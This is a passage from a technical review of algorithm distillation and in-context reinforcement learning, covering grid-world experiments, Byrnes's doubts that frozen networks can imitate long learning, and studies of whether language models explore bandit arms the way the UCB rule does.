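Here $c$ is a constant, $T$ is the number of steps in a history, $n$ is the number of independent histories, and $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many different algorithms the network can represent. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ is the error that remains even for the best of these algorithms, so if the network can't represent the target, more data won't remove this error. $\mathcal{R}$ measures how differently the target and the context algorithm would act. In algorithm distillation the two are the same, so $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.

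With other labels, $\mathcal{R}$ can be enormous. If the contexts come from random choices among five actions and the target always has one definite choice, $\mathcal{R}$ is $5^T$, and its square root is almost 10 million for a single 20-step episode. The models that Lee and colleagues trained on random contexts did well anyway, so the bound must be very loose in such cases. With everything else fixed, a history ten times as long also needs 10,000 times as many examples for the same guarantee. The theorem is more useful for identifying what the model will imitate than for estimating how much data training will take.

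Lin and colleagues also show that transformers can represent, or closely approximate, several standard exploration algorithms. Their construction for small worlds with a fixed list of states has $2H+8$ layers, where $H$ is the episode length. For Dark Room it would need 48 layers, while Laskin and colleagues' network has four. A smaller network might still be able to implement such an algorithm, but the construction doesn't prove that the trained models did.

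The difference between the first two rows of the table also shows up in another slot-machine experiment by Lee and colleagues. The payouts of the ten arms depended on only two hidden numbers, so pulling one arm gave information about the others. The contexts came from a version of Thompson sampling that did not use this connection, and a model that imitated it perfectly would not have used it either. Lee and colleagues instead trained the model with the best arm as the label. It learned to use the connection, easily beat the algorithm that had supplied its contexts, and nearly matched a method designed for this structure.

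### Shuffled histories

Tarasov and colleagues tested whether a model can do without both expert labels, which aren't always available, and the order of episodes. They shuffled the episodes within each history for a 19×19 Dark Room and a 13×13 Key-to-Door, with one history per goal, and compared imitation with several value-learning objectives.

Shuffling the episodes in a learning history should hurt imitation because the skill shown in the context is no longer a good guide to the skill of the next episode, as it is in an ordered history. A clumsy episode may follow a perfect one. The model can still infer the goal from rewards in the context, but its best prediction is then an average of beginner and expert moves towards that goal.

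Q-learning instead trains its estimates of future reward towards

$$Q(c_t,a_t) \approx r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(c_{t+1},a'),$$

where $c_t$ is the context so far, $r_t$ is the reward that follows the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This target connects one step to the next, and it doesn't assume that later episodes are better. A beginner's wrong turn is useful here because it shows that the turn earned little, whereas a clone learns to repeat it.

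With shuffled histories, the value learners did better than imitation in all cases but one, where imitation beat a conservative form of Q-learning that lowers its estimates for actions the data don't support. But the value learners also tended to win with ordered histories, so their lead on shuffled data doesn't measure how much shuffling hurt imitation. It does show that a model can learn more from shuffled histories than it does through imitation.

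Tarasov and colleagues also tried to rebuild an order by drawing random episodes and sorting them by return. In Key-to-Door, the methods designed for saved data beat imitation and plain Q-learning, but in the larger Dark Room only the conservative method kept its lead. Two of the value learners did better there with episodes in random order than with sorted ones, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

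In another experiment, they cut each history into thirds. The table gives average scores on unseen goals in the grid worlds. A score of 1 would match an expert over all 100 test episodes.

| Part of the history | Imitation | Plain Q-learning | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early third | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Middle third | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Late third | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Whole history | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

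Training on the middle third alone still gave 0.46, which suggests that imitation doesn't depend on seeing the whole progression from beginner to expert. The result for the late third is more surprising, because the agents by then succeeded in 81% to 98% of episodes, and Laskin and colleagues' expert-trained models had barely improved. But the source agents still made some random moves in the late third, and these may have been enough to show the model what to do after a miss.

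In simulated robot tasks, imitation scored 0.91 when trained on the last third of the learning history and 0.81 when trained on all of it. These tests lasted four episodes, and several of the tasks need little exploration. For example, a half-cheetah that has to run at an unknown speed can find out within an episode whether it is going too fast. When a task needs little exploration, a beginner's early episodes mostly give the model bad behavior to copy.

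Imbalances in the comparison between imitation and value learning don't seem to explain the result. The value learners received two extra inputs, a signal that an episode had just ended and the current step number. In Key-to-Door, removing both lowered plain Q-learning's score by about a quarter and the conservative form's by less than a tenth, which still left the conservative form well ahead of imitation. Tuning favoured imitation, which was tried with 54 combinations of settings, compared with nine for the conservative form. On a tiny sample of data from XLand-MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with varying rules, imitation scored 0.22 and the value learners scored between 0.40 and 0.46.

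Adding a return-to-go label to imitation, as in a decision transformer, barely changed the average over eight datasets, which went from 0.69 to 0.68. Tarasov and colleagues suspect that requesting a high score discourages exploration in the first few episodes, when the model doesn't yet know where the goal is.

### What these tasks require

Some visible feedback is necessary. In Dark Room the model sees only its own coordinates, which don't depend on where the goal is. If the rewards were hidden, a record of its own play would contain no information about the goal, and it could do no better in its hundredth episode than in its first. Another agent's record might still reveal the goal if that agent stopped there. Feedback can also come from something other than a labelled reward. In Tarasov and colleagues' version, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, so an early ending reveals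 as much as a reward of 1. In the water maze, the hidden platform rises when the agent finds it.

The information the model needs depends on what varies between tasks. In one test, Lee and colleagues fixed the goal in a corner and scrambled the controls, so that "left" might move the agent up. The model could work out the controls from how the agent's coordinates changed, without any reward. Given 100 steps of recorded play, it found the best policy for all 20 new scramblings. A rule that only returned to rewarded squares couldn't do this, because it wouldn't specify which actions lead there. The training data contained many other scramblings of the controls in the same room, so the model was adapting to a familiar kind of change.

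Variety is necessary too, and variety of goals seems to matter more than repeated runs on the same goal. Tarasov and colleagues trained models with either one or five histories per goal, and some of these datasets are roughly similar in size. In the 9×9 Key-to-Door, imitation scored 0.68 with 250 goals and five histories each, and 0.77 with 1,000 goals and one history each, although the second dataset had 250 fewer histories. In the 9×9 Dark Room, it scored 0.35 with 20 goals and five histories each, and 0.54 with 70 goals and one history each. The larger versions of both worlds showed the same pattern. The data also need some variety of behaviour, including attempts that miss the goal.

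The order of the history isn't necessary if the labels are good or if the model learns values. Order probably helps plain imitation, but the results from the middle third suggest that the model doesn't need to be trained on the whole course of improvement. The history doesn't have to come from a real learner either, at least in the grid worlds.

But the methods that replaced the learner in Dark Room relied on the goal's location. The scripted policy in noise distillation used it, and so did the program that labelled the best actions for the decision-pretrained transformer. Researchers can easily supply this information in Dark Room because they place the goal themselves. In a task that nobody knows how to solve, a learner's trial and error may be the only source of good actions, even if a model can later do without most of the record.

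## How far can copied improvement go?

The models in the grid worlds only have to find a hidden square, so they improve for some episodes and then have nothing left to discover. A reinforcement-learning agent can start from random weights and keep improving for millions of steps. Steven Byrnes thinks a frozen network can't copy learning on that scale. In his example, a transformer trains on the record of a DQN learning the Atari game Breakout over a million steps, and then the transformer's training stops. He doubts that it would keep improving over the next 10 million moves until it played far better than the DQN ever had in the data, even if all 10 million moves fitted in its context.

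Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator, one that considered every possible program, would eventually settle on the DQN's own learning algorithm. But a real transformer can only settle on the closest match among its own possible forward passes. A forward pass is one run through the network's layers to produce the next action. Because the copy's weights are frozen, it has to reproduce the effect of the DQN's weight changes with its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its context. Byrnes doubts for the same reason that a model could imitate Joe's month of category theory.

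The argument combines several claims, some much stronger than others, about how many steps a forward pass can carry out in sequence, which learning algorithms training can find, and whether a model can understand a new subject that appears only in its context.

### Steps in sequence

Byrnes accepts that activations can imitate a few weight updates. The simplest case is a learner that predicts $y$ by multiplying $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. It starts with $W = 0$ and takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce its squared error on some examples $(x_i, y_i)$. Its prediction for a new $x$ is then

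$$Wx = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

The right-hand side is a sum over past examples and contains no weights. The better a past example matches the new one, the more it counts. A transformer's attention layers, which look up earlier items in the context, can compute sums like this, so the model can use the stored examples in place of the updated weights.

A second step needs the result of the first, which takes another layer. One reader replied to Byrnes that a transformer with $D$ layers can therefore imitate only about $D$ successive steps in one pass, however long its context is. On this view, the limit comes from the transformer rather than from imitation, and Laskin and colleagues' four-layer network could imitate only about four steps per pass.

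But reproducing the result of a million updates doesn't always take a million steps. If every update shrinks an error by the same factor, repeatedly squaring that factor gives the effect of a million updates in about 20 steps. In Dark Room, the source agent slowly adjusts its weights to a goal that a single reward reveals. For tasks like these, Byrnes goes too far in claiming that the only practical way to know the result of millions of updates is to carry them out. The claim is much more plausible when each discovery depends on the one before, as in the millions of games that the program AlphaZero played against itself.

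A model also gets extra serial steps by acting, because each action is added to its context. In Dark Room, these actions carry very little information. A choice among five actions carries at most 2.3 bits, so the model's own choices contribute at most 186 bits to an 80-step window. Written reasoning can carry far more, since a language model can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there. Byrnes replies that 10,000 forward passes with written reasoning would change nothing in his argument. He can't be right about serial steps, because written reasoning supplies them, so his case has to depend on the other two claims.

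### What training can find

Stored activations can act like weights on a larger scale too. Byrnes grants that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its running summary could in principle hold another learner's billion weights and update them at every step. He doubts that training would find such an update rule, or that the rule would run without using many orders of magnitude more compute than the original learner. The recurrent versions of algorithm distillation don't test this, because their summaries are tiny.

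One reader trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard slot-machine strategy over 50 pulls, and found that it kept learning up to pull 100. This is slight evidence that a copied rule can keep working for longer than the histories it was learned from. But the strategy only has to track a count and an average for each machine, which is far less than a billion weights.

Another critic suggested using imitation to choose the learning algorithm and ordinary gradient updates to carry it out. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle, if the researchers had already written down a family of algorithms that included the teacher's. But he thinks open-ended searches of this kind are impractical. He says even ambitious searches choose among options that take about 100 bits to specify, far fewer than it takes to write a learning algorithm. So the disagreement is mostly about networks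 with frozen weights and what training can practically find, which is narrower than the title of his essay suggests.

Long reinforcement-learning runs might teach a model more about how to learn during a task than imitation does. A model can solve many short tasks with what is already in its weights, but longer tasks offer more reward for learning along the way. RL² already learned its own way of doing this in small environments. Byrnes rejects this route too, at least for learning that takes millions of steps, which he claims no training method can get a frozen network to do. The breadth of his claim makes it easier to test, since success with either imitation or reinforcement learning would count against it.

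### Concepts that are missing from the weights

Byrnes distinguishes information, such as a user's favourite colour, from knowledge that changes how someone thinks about a subject. He imagines giving Grog, a man from 30,000 BC, a database of 1,000 modern textbooks and the task of designing a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Grog looks up a safety limit for pulsed lasers but doesn't know what a laser is. He would need years of study before the database was any use to him. Byrnes predicts that a language model given a textbook on a wholly unfamiliar science in its context window would be nearly as helpless, and couldn't criticise the science or build on it.

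One reader objected that having 1,000 books on a shelf is different from working through all of them in order, which a model with an enormous context could do. Byrnes's prediction is an intuition about what current networks can do, and he has no measurement to settle the question. Researchers could test it with an existing subject by removing everything that uses linear algebra, for example, from the training data and training a model on the rest. They would then give one copy of the model a linear algebra textbook in its context and train another copy on the same textbook. If Byrnes is right, the first copy should manage the early exercises but fail at problems that combine many chapters. Removing linear algebra would be difficult because so much of science uses it, but a more isolated subject would also work.

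*What are the real problems of continual learning?* takes a position between Byrnes and the critics. Language models often learn a new task well in context, but have no reliable way to carry what they learned into later tasks. They can write notes, reuse compressed activations from earlier documents, or be trained to make the same predictions without a context as they made with it. The essay suggests that combining these methods might be enough, and that cost often stops people from doing so. It also says something more basic may be missing, since no model can keep unlimited notes in view or train on every context it has seen.

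*Prosaic Continual Learning* is more optimistic about notes. The system it describes keeps short memories in the context and longer documentation on disk, and already works to some extent in software projects. The paper attributes the remaining failures to models being bad at writing and using notes. Writing a good note is hard because the model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't. More training might fix that, but Grog's problem would remain if the notes depended on concepts that the fresh copy couldn't grasp.

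Byrnes also doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and get them into their own weights. In autumn 2026, AI systems proved a series of famous open problems in mathematics. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a model can reach new insights in a field even if a mathematician would learn the field more efficiently. The proofs show that models can do more than repeat what is known, but they don't settle Byrnes's doubt, because a proof can combine existing concepts in a new way without requiring the model to build a new field and then think in its terms for years. The systems also weren't trained by imitation alone, so their success is weak evidence about learners that only copy. It is more relevant to Byrnes's broader claim about every kind of training.

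That claim is hard to test if every success counts as recombination. One reader pointed out that models can do programming tasks that take a person eight hours, and that a person learns something while doing them. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which he estimates would take a century of reading day and night, could do them without learning anything new. He may be right, but to test the claim, the two sides need to agree in advance on what would count as a new concept.

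### A kitchen with an unfamiliar partner

Copied improvement can also fail on a much smaller problem. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a cooking game in which two agents prepare and deliver dishes together. Each agent sees only part of the kitchen. The recipe changes after every successful delivery, and a wrong delivery loses points. The model has to work out over repeated episodes how its partner behaves, and the partner never changes.

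For each kitchen, the training data came from an agent that learned alongside 80 different partners, all produced by reinforcement learning. The test partners followed scripts. The least capable contributed almost nothing, while the most capable could do nearly the whole job alone. Jing and colleagues compared algorithm distillation and the decision-pretrained transformer with an agent that acted at random:

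| Kitchen | Algorithm distillation | Decision-pretrained transformer | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the familiar kitchens, average | 12.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 |
| Familiar kitchen "demo wide" | 5.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| Familiar kitchen "test wide" | −7.9 | −15.9 | 0.0 |
| Two new kitchens, average | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

Over all six familiar kitchens, algorithm distillation averaged 8.1 and random actions averaged 7.4. These averages are less informative than they look, because scores in the four first-row kitchens depended almost entirely on the partner. Even a random agent scored between 35 and 40 there with the most capable partner, and no method scored above zero with the two least capable. The two wide kitchens are more informative. The models did much better than random in one and much worse in the other, "test wide". They probably knew enough to deliver dishes in "test wide" but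 delivered the wrong ones, whereas a random agent rarely delivers anything.

More importantly, the scores stayed flat over 100 episodes with the same partner. The models started with some cooking skill but didn't adapt it. Lengthening the context from 250 to 2,000 steps made no consistent difference, and 10,000 steps helped only in some settings. Larger networks trained for longer did modestly better with new partners, but their scores still didn't rise from one episode to the next. Adding a recurrent memory changed little. Showing the models their partner's actions reduced the losses in "test wide", but both models still scored below the random agent.

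Noticing that a partner never fetches ingredients is a simple inference that needs neither millions of updates nor a new science, so Byrnes's limits don't explain the failure very well. The training data may just have had too few partners. In Key-to-Door, models trained on a similar number of tasks also improved only a little, though the two games are so different that the comparison is loose. The switch from trained partners to scripted ones must have made the test harder, but Jing and colleagues report that the problem persisted with trained partners that were unfamiliar to the model. A model trained on the same data to maximise reward scored about the same as algorithm distillation, with 8.3 in the familiar kitchens and 3.4 in the new ones, so the problem isn't specific to imitation.

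### When the task changes halfway

The partners in the kitchen and the goals in Dark Room stayed the same throughout. Run and Ding argue that the main danger in a changing environment is stale context, meaning evidence that was accurate when the model collected it but no longer applies.

The formula from Ma and colleagues, which weights each possible goal by its fit to the history, shows why a copied learner may handle a moved goal badly in Dark Room. Suppose the context contains a reward at (6,5) and, after the goal has moved, a later visit to (6,5) that earned nothing. No fixed goal could produce both, so every possible goal has a probability of zero and the formula gives no answer. A real network's behavior then depends on how it extrapolates. Once the old rewards have left the context, it may start searching again, because stretches without rewards in its training data usually came from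 beginners.

Remembering old conditions is sometimes better than forgetting them. If the goal alternates between two squares, a model with a good memory could try the other square first after each move, while one that discards everything has to search the room. Run and Ding therefore want tests to vary what changes, how suddenly it changes, whether old conditions return and how easily the agent can notice the change.

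They also recommend measuring dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best it could have done under the rules in force at the time. Over $K$ episodes it is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (G^*_k - G_k),$$

where $G_k$ is the return in episode $k$ and $G^*_k$ is the best possible return in that episode. If the best possible return is always 16, a model that scores 16 for 90 episodes and then 0 for ten after the goal moves still averages 14.4. Its regret is 160, all of it from the last ten episodes, which shows that it never recovered.

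This limit may come more from the training data than from the method. Researchers could record learners in tasks that change and train a model on those histories. The trained model might then learn to discard outdated evidence, but it would still need testing on kinds of change absent from the data.

### Stopping the teacher early

Byrnes complains that research on algorithm distillation confuses learning a skill from the teacher with learning how to learn. Suppose someone watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat a boss in a video game, then beats it in two attempts using the same strategy. The viewer has learned how to beat that boss but may be no better at learning anything else. Similarly, a distilled model that improves faster than its source algorithm may have learned the source's skills without learning how to learn.

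To test whether a model has acquired the teacher's learning rule, Byrnes proposes ending the training histories well before the teacher has finished improving. A model that has acquired the rule should go on to discover better strategies that the data never showed. A higher score alone wouldn't show this, since the models trained by noise distillation beat their data largely by removing random mistakes. The later part of the task has to require something that the earlier part doesn't contain.

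Key-to-Door would suit this. Researchers could cut each history just before the agent first opens the door, so the training data would show agents getting better at finding keys but never opening a door. They would then test the model on new tasks for long enough that it would sometimes reach the door by chance. A model that had learned to repeat whatever earns a reward should start returning to the door after collecting the key, while one that had learned only how agents find keys would not respond to the second reward. Running the source algorithm on the same tasks would show how much improvement was possible.

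The existing evidence points towards failure. Zisman and colleagues' model learned only to collect the key when its data rarely showed the door being reached, but that data came from policies with no learning rule to copy. A failure with real learning histories would be more informative, but if the network were small, it still wouldn't show that Byrnes is right about large ones. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with larger networks and more varied tasks, and measure how far each model improves beyond the point where its data stopped. Byrnes's pessimism would look justified if that distance stayed near zero as the models grew, but his claim that frozen networks can't copy long learning would become hard to defend if it kept increasing.

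## Do models pick up the exploration habits of the learners they copy?

When a model copies a beginner's wandering in Dark Room, it may have learned to search or only to move clumsily. The difference is easier to detect in slot-machine tasks, because researchers can use a teacher whose choices all follow a known formula, including when it passes up a good option to try an uncertain one. They can then test separately whether a model explores as often as its teacher and whether it explores for the same reasons.

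### Regret and the UCB rule

The slot machines in earlier examples are a case of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which each arm pays out at random around its own fixed average and the player sees only the payout of the arm just pulled. The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}).$$

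Here $\mu^*$ is the best arm's average reward and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the arm pulled at step $t$. If the best arm averages 0.6, each pull of an arm that averages 0.4 adds 0.2, regardless of the reward from that pull.

A greedy player tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the best average so far. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, the other does so with probability 0.4, and both give 0 otherwise. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the better arm gives 0 on its first pull and the worse arm gives 1. The better arm's average is then 0 and the worse arm's average always stays above 0, so the player never pulls the better arm again. In those runs, regret grows by 0.2 with each further pull.

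The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. It pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average so far, $n_a$ is how often the player has pulled it, and $t$ is the number of pulls so far. Suppose that at $t = 12$, arm A has averaged 0.6 over 10 pulls and arm B has averaged 0.5 over 2 pulls. Greedy play takes A. UCB gives A a score of 0.6 + 0.70 = 1.30 and B a score of 0.5 + 1.58 = 2.08, so it takes B. Each pull of B shrinks B's bonus. While B is left alone, its bonus grows slowly with $\ln t$, so UCB eventually returns to every arm. Its regret grows only about as fast as the logarithm of $T$, and the average loss per pull shrinks towards zero.

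A player could explore as often as UCB without following its rule, for example by pulling a random arm on a fixed share of turns. Swapping the pull counts would expose the difference. If A had 2 pulls and B had 10, with each arm's average unchanged, UCB would switch to A, which would score 2.18 to B's 1.20. The random explorer would pull B as often as before. Psychologists call UCB's kind of exploration directed and the other kind random.

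### When the odd and even arms swap

Laskin and colleagues used UCB as the source algorithm in a bandit with 10 arms and 100 pulls. The reward was mostly under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training, and mostly under even-numbered arms equally often in the test.

The model trained on UCB's histories did nearly as well as UCB, including after the swap. The expert-trained model did badly in both settings, although it beat random choice when the odd arms were the rewarding ones. A model that has never seen exploration can still guess an odd arm and stay with it, which helps until the rewards move to the even arms. RL² did well on the training tasks but not after the swap. Neglecting even arms was a good strategy in training because they rarely gave rewards.

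UCB has no such preference and tries all ten arms in every run, regardless of which ones usually give high rewards. Every history used to train its copy therefore includes pulls of the even arms. Here the copy benefits from imitating an algorithm with no prior information about which arms tend to be good.

The result shows that the model tries the arms and responds to their rewards, but not that it computes anything like UCB's bonus. A cruder rule, such as trying each arm once or twice and staying with the best, might have scored almost as well over 100 pulls. Even-numbered arms were also rewarding in some training tasks, so the swap changed how often this happened but didn't introduce it.

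### Language models without special training

A language model's training data already includes a great deal about slot machines, and perhaps about UCB itself. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is enough for a model to explore well. They described a bandit in words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and gave each model its past choices and payouts before every pull. In the main version, one of five arms paid 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the others did so with probability 0.4. Each run lasted 100 pulls.

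Reward alone was a poor measure over so few pulls. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4's median reward over ten runs was higher than UCB's, yet in five of those runs it never chose the best arm in the last 50 pulls, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a suffix failure. This matters because a player who never pulls the best arm can't find out that it is best. Greedy play failed this way in 48% of runs. Bad luck on the first five pulls is enough to explain failure in at least 35% of runs, by the same arithmetic as in the two-armed example. With GPT-4's runs extended to 500 pulls, more than 60% ended in suffix failure, and its reward fell well below UCB's.

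Some prompts produced the opposite problem. When GPT-4 had to answer with a probability for each arm, it had no suffix failures, but it kept pulling all the arms about equally often and so never used what it had found.

In the main version, the only combination that avoided both problems was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each arm's pulls and average payout, and a chance to reason before answering. It had a suffix failure in one of 40 runs of 200 pulls, compared with five when a plain list of past pulls replaced the summary.

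*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at why such models fail, using three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. With ten arms and 50 pulls, the two larger models tried about 6.5 arms on average and the smallest tried four. The models mostly stopped trying new arms after about ten pulls. The smallest, with 2 billion weights, also tended to copy repeated choices in its context. When one arm filled the recent history, the model chose that arm 96% of the time, even if it paid badly. The largest model, with 27 billion weights, did so only 14% of the time. It instead greedily favored the best-paying arm it had tried.

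When they also asked the largest model to write out the UCB calculation before each choice, it identified the right arm in 87% of cases. Even when the calculation was right, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried. So a model can write out a correct reason for exploring without acting on it.

All of these models are old or small, but the problem persists to some extent, since *Failing to Explore* (2026) describes it in language models working on interactive tasks. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) describes another bias, which UCB can't have. The meanings of the options influence how a model explores, so it may avoid an arm because of its name.

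### Training language models on UCB's choices

UCB starts every run knowing nothing about the arms, so its runs count as learning histories here, and training a language model to predict its choices is algorithm distillation. Papers in this area often call these runs expert data, but UCB is an expert only at learning.

Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models at the time, on a few dozen UCB runs presented as plain lists of choices and payouts. They then tested it on 16 kinds of bandit. To compare players across bandits with different payouts, they counted how often each one earned significantly more than another. Flash won 27.7% of these comparisons before training and 65.6% after. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro won 60.0% with its best prompt, and UCB won 90.6%. Draws count against both players, so the percentages depend on which other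 players are included, but the improvement is large.

Nie and colleagues also fitted a curve to each player's regret, with one part that grows like a power of the logarithm of $T$ and one that grows linearly. The linear part means that the player keeps losing at the same rate however long it plays. Fine-tuning moved Flash towards the first kind of growth, although this happened for far fewer models on the harder bandits. This is reasonable evidence that the student keeps finding better arms, but it is less informative about how the student explores, because Nie and colleagues counted pulls of the best and the least-used arm only for untrained models. On bandits with 0-or-1 payouts, untrained Flash, given a summary, had pulled the best arm 9.3% of the time after 100 pulls and 10.7% after 1,000, while UCB's share rose from 32.7% to 65.0%.

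Nie and colleagues then tried giving the student UCB's calculations as well as its choices. Some of the training data listed each arm's average and bonus, so the model had only to add the two numbers and pick the arm with the largest total. In the ordinary bandits, this sharply lowered the student's win rate, to 28.3%. They suggest that the full list of pulls contains richer information, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that UCB's choice depends only on those two numbers. In a film-recommendation task, where the bonus depends on each user's tastes and is hard to compute, including it in training and testing raised the win rate from 28.6% to 89.3%.

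Schmied and colleagues used a larger dataset of 32,000 UCB runs, each 50 pulls long. They trained the smallest Gemma model on two versions, one with UCB's calculation written out and one with only its choices. Both trained models had about the same regret as UCB. So a model can match UCB's results without seeing the calculation, at least over 50 pulls.

Training the same model by reinforcement learning on its own payouts helped less. Schmied and colleagues found that it raised the share of arms the model tried by only 12 percentage points. An extra reward for trying a new arm during training raised that share further, from 50% to 70%. Making the models try every arm at the start helped most. The largest Gemma then came close to UCB without any fine-tuning, so its main weakness was collecting evidence rather than using it.

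### Exploring as often, but for other reasons

A model can achieve low regret even when its strategy has changed. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025, not the decision transformer group) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on five-armed bandits and compared their choices with UCB's. One student learned from UCB's choices with the calculation written out. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever it chose the arm UCB would have chosen, and had to work out for itself how to match UCB. A third was rewarded with the arms' payouts.

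Training runs lasted 50 pulls and test runs lasted 300. The table shows results for the larger models on the kind of bandit they trained on, where payouts vary continuously and can be negative. A greedy pull chooses the arm with the highest average payout so far.

| Player | Reward per pull | Greedy pulls | Runs without the best arm from pull 150 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB (the teacher) | 1.04 | 95.4% | 3 of 64 |
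| Trained on UCB's written calculation | 1.05 | 95.5% | 4 of 64 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 97.0% | 6 of 64 |
| Rewarded with payouts | 1.01 | 91.7% | 3 of 64 |
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 65.4% | 0 of 64 |
| Greedy play | 1.01 | 98.3% | 16 of 64 |

Chen and colleagues show regret only in graphs, but it can be roughly estimated from the rewards. Over 300 pulls, the untrained model's regret was about 75 higher than UCB's, while the regret of the two students that learned from UCB was about 3 lower, a difference small enough to be chance. The untrained model explored far more than any other player in the table and never abandoned the best arm, yet it earned the least. Exploring a lot is of little use if it doesn't depend on what the player still needs to find out.

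The student that learned from the written calculation explored almost exactly as often as its teacher, and the one rewarded for matching UCB explored a little less. Chen and colleagues conclude that training makes models more prone to giving up on the best arm early, but the counts are too small to support much of a comparison with UCB. Among the smaller models, the student rewarded for matching failed in 11 of 64 runs, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the same model had failed in 8 runs before training, so the tendency may predate training.

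The students' written reasoning is better evidence. In 98% of its explanations, the larger model rewarded for matching UCB used the formula

$$\hat\mu_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_a+1)}{n_a}}.$$

This looks like UCB without the total number of pulls, so an arm's bonus no longer grows while the arm is left alone. Suppose arm A keeps averaging 0.6, arm B has given no reward in two pulls, and UCB and the student both set $C$ to 0.5, the constant that the teacher used in place of $\sqrt2$. UCB tries B again at about pull 70, when B's bonus has grown to 0.73. The student's bonus for B stays at 0.37, below A's average, so the student never tries B again. It keeps pulling A even if B is the better arm and was merely unlucky, a mistake that UCB would correct.

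The training reward did little to separate the two rules because they agree most of the time. UCB's pulls were greedy 83% of the time in the first 50 pulls and more often after that, so a student that never explored would still earn most of the reward for matching them. The student's formula also avoids a step, since the prompt lists each arm's pulls but not their total, which the correct formula needs. Chen and colleagues found the correct formula in the model's early attempts, usually with arithmetic mistakes, and suspect that training penalized the formula for those mistakes. The final model's arithmetic was still poor. In one printed example, it leaves out the square root for three of the five arms.

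The student trained on written calculations learned the right formula, but only within the range of its training. Its errors jumped at pull 51, one pull past the end of the training runs. Another version, trained only on payouts of 0 and 1, did poorly with negative ones. On one bandit with negative payouts, 78% of its choices contradicted its own calculation. Lowering every arm's average by 1 raised this to 89%, and raising every average by 1 cut it to 44%. Neither shift would change UCB's choices, because adding the same amount to every arm doesn't change which score is highest.

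A student's greediness can help in a short game, because each exploratory pull gives up some immediate reward, but in a long game it loses a lot of reward. If 6 runs in 64 have settled permanently on an arm that yields 0.5 less than the best one, the average loss across all runs is about 0.05 per pull for the rest of the game. Greediness also does more harm when rewards are noisy, because a few unlucky pulls are then much weaker evidence that an arm is bad. Chen and colleagues found that their students did badly on bandits where noisier rewards made the best arm harder to identify.

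### People as teachers

Nie and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people mixed directed and random exploration. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) estimated how much language models use each kind. Models that reason before answering explored in a more directed way than models that don't, and reached human levels when the payouts stayed fixed. They fell short of people when the payouts changed over time. Basic models had about the same regret as people in the fixed task but used different strategies, so similar regret is no better evidence that a model uses a human strategy than that it uses UCB.

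A model could instead learn to explore directly from people. In *Centaur*, a preprint that later appeared in *Nature*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on the choices people made in psychology experiments. The model is meant to predict human behaviour, including mistakes, so it would have failed if it had explored as efficiently as UCB.

The closest evidence comes from the two-step task, which tests planning more than exploration. A first choice usually leads to one of two further choices and occasionally to the other, and the second choice may earn a reward. Some people repeat a first choice that ended in reward, a strategy called model-free. Others take into account whether the first choice led where it usually does, which is called model-based. Many people do some of both. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of the model Centaur, reports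 that Centaur playing by itself reproduces the human spread, with one group near each extreme and others in between. When Centaur predicts the choices of new participants, its average loss is 0.51, which corresponds to giving the choice they actually made a probability of about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing between two options.

An accurate imitator should produce such a spread almost automatically. Its first few choices will look like those of one kind of participant, and since it treats its own choices as evidence about who is playing, it will keep playing that way. The same self-delusion made the imitator in the five-armed bandit stay with a bad arm, but here it helps, because the model is supposed to behave like one particular person rather than an average of everyone.

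The critique objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for the model-based strategy. That isn't decisive by itself, because a network could learn to do the calculation without a component built for it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more broadly that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of cognition, and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. This seems right about what prediction can establish. If people pull the less familiar of two arms on a third of their turns, a model can predict that share well without representing their uncertainty.

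Researchers could test Centaur's exploration by giving it pairs of bandit histories with the same average payouts but the pull counts of two arms swapped. People who explore in a directed way should change their choices when the counts change. If Centaur's choices shift about as much as people's on the same pairs, it has learned what their exploration responds to. If its choices don't shift, it has learned at most how often people explore.

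## What do models learn from the drafts and mistakes of students?

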